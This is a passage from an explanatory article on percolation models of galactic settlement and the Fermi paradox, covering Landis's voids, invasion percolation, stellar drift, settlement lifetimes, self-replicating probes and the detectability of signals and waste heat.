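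This reply shows that our isolation is compatible with a galactic civilization, but it doesn't make one more likely. If most habitable worlds were settled, most people in the galaxy would presumably live on them, so it would be surprising to find ourselves elsewhere, which it wouldn't be in an unsettled galaxy. Kinouchi also took the formula from other physical systems, and proposed a colonization model to test the idea but had not yet reported results.

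Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi (2018), in *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, later presented a model in which the settled region grows slowly and has large voids. Their model generalizes invasion percolation, which physicists devised to describe one fluid pushing another out of porous rock. The standard process works as follows when applied to stars.

1. Give every star a random number between 0 and 1, which stands for the difficulty of settling it.
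2. Begin with one settled star.
3. Find all the empty stars next to the settled region.
4. Settle the one with the lowest number, and no other.
5. Repeat from step 3.

Settlers pass over a difficult star as long as an easier one is available anywhere on the frontier. On an infinite cubic grid they can always find an easier one, because the stars with difficulty numbers below the critical probability of 0.3116 form an infinite cluster. Once the settlers reach this cluster, they hardly ever take a star with a higher number. The settled region therefore takes on the fractal shape of a cluster at the critical point. The number of settled stars within a distance R grows roughly as R^2.5, while the total number of stars grows as R³, so the settled share falls by about two-thirds each time R increases tenfold.

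Invasion percolation reaches the critical state without any adjustment, which removes a weakness of Landis's explanation: it works only if P and D are close to a critical combination, and there is no particular reason why they would be. But in invasion percolation a whole civilization settles only one star at a time, always the easiest. Colonies thousands of light years apart would have to agree on which star that was, while Landis's colonies act independently. Independent colonies would produce a similar pattern only if difficult stars took vastly longer to settle than easy ones.

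The standard process is also slow. At one new colony every 1,000 years, a civilization would have 10 million colonies after 10 billion years, or one for every 10,000 stars in the galaxy. Most stars would then be empty whatever the shape of the settled region. If growth were much faster, settlers would eventually run out of easy stars, because the galaxy is finite, and would start settling the difficult ones in the voids.

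Galera and colleagues conclude that looking for civilizations around nearby stars may be a mistake. Uncolonized stars cluster in large regions, so if the Sun is in a void, its neighbours probably are too. Kinouchi gave another reason in 2001, that a civilization close to us would already have had time to get here. He recommended searching distant stars for radio, laser or neutrino signals, and looking for artificial features in star clusters and nearby galaxies.

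That advice depends on the voids being large. In Landis's model with P well above the critical probability, most voids contain a single star whose neighbours are all inhabited by people who don't travel. If Earth were in such a void, the nearest suitable stars would be the best place to look.

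## Whether the empty regions stay empty and silent

The voids in Landis's model last because the non-colonizing civilizations around them never die out, never decide to colonize and never move. None of these conditions is likely to hold for long, and settlers can enter a void as soon as one fails.

### Colonies that die or change their minds

Settlement stopped spreading in Wiley's repeat of Landis's simulation. Wiley also ran the simulation with two additional rules, keeping six neighbours per star and P at one third. One rule makes colonies die after 20 steps. The other gives every colony a 1% chance per step of switching from non-colonizing to colonizing or back. Settlement filled the grid with either rule alone, and did so faster with both.

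The death of a barrier world can open the barrier because settlers can only colonize unoccupied stars. If a colonizing neighbour is still alive, it can found a new colony there, which has its own one-in-three chance of becoming a colonizing civilization and settling the stars beyond. Otherwise, settlers get another chance when that colony dies.

A short lifetime can end the expansion instead. With P at one third, a colonizing civilization must found three colonies on average to leave one colonizing successor. If most of its neighbours are alive, it has to wait for some of them to die before founding more colonies, and it may die first. Wiley describes a threshold lifetime below which the whole civilization dies out before filling the available space. The threshold is lower when P is higher.

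When colonies can switch between colonizing and non-colonizing, voids fill much as they do in Hair and Hedman's model, even if no colonies die. A non-colonizing civilization has to start colonizing only once to settle the empty stars next to it. Colonies also switch equally often in both directions, so in the long run about half of them are colonizing, whatever P was at the start. That share is well above the critical probability of 0.31.

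Wiley concludes that any chance of switching guarantees that settlers reach every star if they have enough time. But his time steps aren't tied to years, and the galaxy is only about 10 billion years old. For half of all one-star voids to survive that long, the six worlds around each void would have to take 87 billion years on average to switch. For half of them to survive a million years, the average would still have to be 8.7 million years. The million-year case matters only if the expansion reached our neighbourhood recently, which would be a coincidence, since Hart's settlers could have crossed the galaxy at almost any time in its history.

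Colony deaths also strengthen Wiley's objection that several civilizations could together cover the galaxy, because when a barrier world dies, newcomers can settle there and spread into the voids. Wiley notes that estimates of how many civilizations have ever arisen in the galaxy rarely fall below 10,000. If 10,000 civilizations each settled 10 million stars in random parts of the galaxy, about 37% of its 100 billion stars would remain unvisited. If each settled 50 million, less than 1% would. The estimates are guesses, however, and Landis can reply that civilizations are much rarer.

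### Moving stars

Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. In a million years, a star drifts about 100 light years from its former neighbours, more than three times the maximum travel distance that Landis assumed. The worlds around a void therefore scatter, and colonizing civilizations come within range of stars that are still empty.

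Landis acknowledged in NASA's 1993 proceedings that his model ignores this drift, and put the time scale at about a million years. He thought it impossible to predict how alien societies would behave over such periods. But he argued that a civilization that had gone millions of years without colonizing would probably have become stable and have no need to start.

This reply covers the non-colonizing civilizations, but the drift also gives colonizing civilizations new stars to settle. Landis could extend his reply to the colonizing ones, because under his rules they lose their drive to colonize when they run out of free stars. He would then have to assume that none of them ever regains it when new stars arrive, which is the kind of assumption about uniform motives that he criticized in other explanations.

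The astronomer Jason Wright explained the problem with static models in Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (2020). If the stars stand still, a colony soon runs out of nearby stars to settle, but if they move, waiting long enough will always bring new ones.

Wright had modelled this process with Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019). In their model, stars move in random directions, and settlers can use only some of them. The title refers to Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a world is habitable but people cannot settle it. Each settled system sends a ship to whichever free system it can reach soonest. Ships have a maximum range and speed, and a settlement needs time to build its next ship. Every civilization colonizes, and in the first part of the study settlements last forever.

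If the stars stood still, such an expansion could halt for lack of targets. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that nearly all usable systems are connected once they have an average of about 3.7 others within range. An endless cluster first appears at a lower average of 2.74.

When the stars move, the expansion continues even below that density. Settled stars carry their inhabitants into new territory, and the fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second. At that speed, the frontier crosses the galaxy's width of 100,000 light years in 300 million years. The crossing takes at most this long, whatever the range and speed of the ships.

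Filling in the stars behind the frontier need not take long either. One civilization becomes 100 billion after about 37 doublings, so the galaxy has had time to fill unless each settlement takes more than 270 million years to found another. If stars are as dense as they are near the Sun and all are usable, settlers would be that slow only if their ships could not travel 0.07 light years.

The same study gives a formula for how often stars pass within range of each other. For Landis's five Sun-like stars within 30 light years, the formula implies that a new one comes within range about every 80,000 years. If nearly all such stars have inhabitants, and a third of them would send ships to any free star, the chance that the Sun has no colonizing neighbour is 19% at any given moment, but only about 0.3% throughout a million years.

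Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues include Landis's model among those that treat stars as static, and argue that such models cannot show that large empty regions would last. They are right that distance alone cannot keep a region empty for long. But their crossing times assume that settlements survive and never stop sending ships, so the calculation does not rule out Landis's suggestion that the drive to colonize fades.

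### Settlements with limited lifetimes

In the second part of the study, settlements die. Death here means that a settlement can no longer send ships, whether because its people are extinct, its resources have run out or its culture has permanently changed. Others can then settle the system again. In the long run, births and deaths balance when

X = 1 − T_l / T_s,

where X is the share of usable systems that have living settlements, T_s is the average lifetime of a settlement, and T_l is the average time it takes to send out a ship when there are free systems to settle. If T_l is 100,000 years and settlements last a million, 90% of usable systems have inhabitants. If they last 125,000 years, 20% do. If they last less than 100,000 years, a settlement on average dies before it can replace itself, and X falls to zero.

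Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested the formula in 117 simulations of 10,000 usable systems each, with ships that could fly 10 light years at 1% of the speed of light. Some civilizations survived where the formula predicted extinction. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but needed 210,000 years on average to send out a ship. The surviving civilizations were in pockets where usable stars happened to lie close together, so neighbours could resettle each other's systems after each collapse. Large regions between the pockets stayed empty.

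Earth could be in one of these regions, or in a usable system that happens to be vacant now. It may have had settlers in the distant past, since geological processes would have destroyed most traces of them. The study therefore estimates the chance that a given system has been unsettled for at least a million years. In a run where a few clusters of some tens of systems survived, that chance was about 89%.

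In another case, 3% of all systems are usable and settlements last a million years. The formula implies that about 65% of the usable systems are then inhabited, yet a vacant one has roughly a 10% chance of having been vacant for the past million years. Earth's isolation would be only mildly surprising in such a crowded galaxy. This result depends heavily on the length of vacancy considered. The authors chose a million years partly because their simulations covered no more than that. For 10 million years, the formula gives a chance of less than one in 100 million, but they expect that longer simulations would show a smaller drop.

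The later model explains Earth's emptiness differently from Landis's. In his model, a region stays empty because the civilizations around it permanently occupy their stars and refuse to colonize. In the later model, a society that stays at home blocks nobody, and a system is empty because its last settlers died and no others have come yet. This emptiness is temporary, so stellar motion does not undermine the explanation.

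The explanation has a weakness much like his. If settlements last far longer than they take to send out a ship, nearly every usable system is inhabited, and if they die out too soon, none are. The pockets are less sensitive to lifetime, but they form only when usable stars are neither too sparse nor too dense. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also give every settlement the same average lifetime and the same ships. They concede that these would vary in reality, and that the fastest-expanding settlements would probably dominate. If colonies inherit whatever makes their parents last, a single long-lived lineage could fill the regions the others leave empty.

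### Self-reproducing probes

Tipler argued that a civilization would fill the galaxy with uncrewed probes that build copies of themselves at each star and send them on. Landis understood him to mean that a maximum travel distance would not limit such probes, and replied that they are a poor way to gather information. A probe that can copy itself must be much more complicated than one that only explores, as a car factory is more complicated than a car. After a few generations, it would therefore make more sense to stop building probes that copy themselves and build simple ones.

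The best time to switch from building factories to building simple probes depends on how long the senders will wait. Suppose a factory probe can build either two copies of itself or 20 simple probes in each generation. Senders who want results after one generation should choose the 20 simple probes. If they can wait ten generations, they should let the factories copy themselves for nine, which gives 512 factories, and then build 10,240 simple probes. Landis accepted that the number of factory generations could be large if the senders would wait many orders of magnitude longer than one trip takes, but he thought this unlikely. At 10 light years per trip, crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 generations, so impatient senders would never fill it. But a single civilization would be enough to fill it if it were patient or wanted probes for something other than information.

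Wiley adds that the senders need to build only the first generation, and that the probes can carry on after their makers die out. He estimates that between 100 and 100 billion of them should be in the solar system now. Even the lower figure assumes that 100,000 stellar societies have existed, that a tenth of them launched probes, and that each mission reached 1% of the galaxy. If only one society in 100,000 launched any, the expected number would be 0.01.

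Sagan and Newman thought that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes, because a mutated probe might keep copying itself until it had consumed the galaxy. Wiley replies that filling the galaxy takes only about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. The comparison depends on engineers making a probe that copies itself at least as reliably as a cell does. It also leaves out the scale of the harm, since a runaway probe might threaten everybody while a cancer kills one person.

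The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand raised the possibility that some probes would evolve into predators and eat the rest. Wiley answers that predators could not catch probes already heading away from them, because predators must also stop at each star to reproduce. But they could keep other probes out of the region beyond them, and if predators arose in enough places, they could enclose the whole expansion. The result would resemble Landis's model, with predators in place of non-colonizing civilizations. Wiley thinks that reliable copying would make this rare, and that other civilizations' probes would reach the regions left empty.

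In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) argues that percolation does not limit probes at all. Unlike colonists, who need somewhere to live, probes need only raw materials, and according to Ellery the vast majority of stars in the galaxy's disc have rocky bodies that could supply them. Probes would search every system in turn rather than spread under population pressure.

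In Landis's terms, such probes still percolate, but with P far above the critical probability, Pc. If a probe can target any star system within 30 light years, Pc is only about 1%. P would be the chance that a probe succeeds in sending out copies, and cultural differences would not lower it, since all the probes follow the same design. Even if nine probes in ten failed, P would be about ten times Pc.

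One safeguard Ellery proposes against runaway copying could again limit expansion. The builders could cap the number of generations, much as most human cells can divide only a certain number of times. A cap well below 10,000 would leave much of the galaxy unvisited if each trip covered 10 light years.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that once artificial intelligence can run industry in space, small probes become so cheap that at least some civilizations would send them out as backups. Ivliev concludes that probably no old, stable civilization within reach of us ever developed such industry.

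The absence of probes is less certain than the absence of colonists, because a small, inactive machine would be easy to miss. Wiley considers undetected probes the best explanation that still allows for other civilizations in the galaxy. Ellery suggests searching the Moon for unusual isotope ratios that nuclear reactors might have left there.

### Why settled regions would be silent

If the galaxy contains large settled regions, it is puzzling that astronomers have heard nothing from them. Landis answers in the NASA proceedings that astronomers are probably listening at the wrong frequency, because civilizations that want to talk across interstellar distances would use lasers instead of radio.

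A beam spreads in proportion to its wavelength. Landis compares a laser at 500 nanometres with a microwave transmitter at 5 millimetres, a wavelength 10,000 times as long. If the transmitters have equal power and width, the laser's beam is 10,000 times narrower and therefore 100 million times as intense when it arrives. Each laser photon carries 10,000 times as much energy, so the same power produces a ten-thousandth as many photons. Even if the number of photons limits how much information the beam can carry, the laser is still 10,000 times better.

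This explains well why we would not overhear colonies talking to each other. After 10 light years, a microwave beam from a transmitter 10 metres wide would be about 300 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A laser beam from a transmitter of the same width would be only about 5 million kilometres wide, and would almost never cross the Earth by accident. But a civilization that wanted us to notice it could aim a laser at us, and Landis's argument does not explain why none has.

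The argument also leaves out unintended signals, such as stray radio from the radar that astronomers use to study planets. According to figures collected in *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks*, past surveys could have detected a planetary radar only out to about 42 light years, so a settled region farther away could use powerful radar without our knowing.

The same study uses percolation to model contact by signal. Civilizations with limited lifetimes arise at different times, and two of them are linked if one can hear the other. Nobody travels or founds colonies, so the results have no bearing on whether Landis's voids would last. The results do show that if signals are detectable much farther away than light can travel in a civilization's lifetime, many civilizations could hear others but few would last long enough to receive a reply. The author states that this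 does not resolve the Fermi paradox.

Waste heat is harder to hide than radio, because any civilization that uses energy eventually gives it off as heat, however it communicates. Ellery reports that searches with two infrared satellites found no stars surrounded by shells of energy collectors, although dust around a star can produce a similar glow. A survey that Ivliev cites looked for whole galaxies in which civilizations had turned much of the starlight into heat, and found no obvious cases. These searches are evidence against civilizations that capture most of their stars' light, but colonies that use only a small fraction of it could fill a large region without being detected this way.
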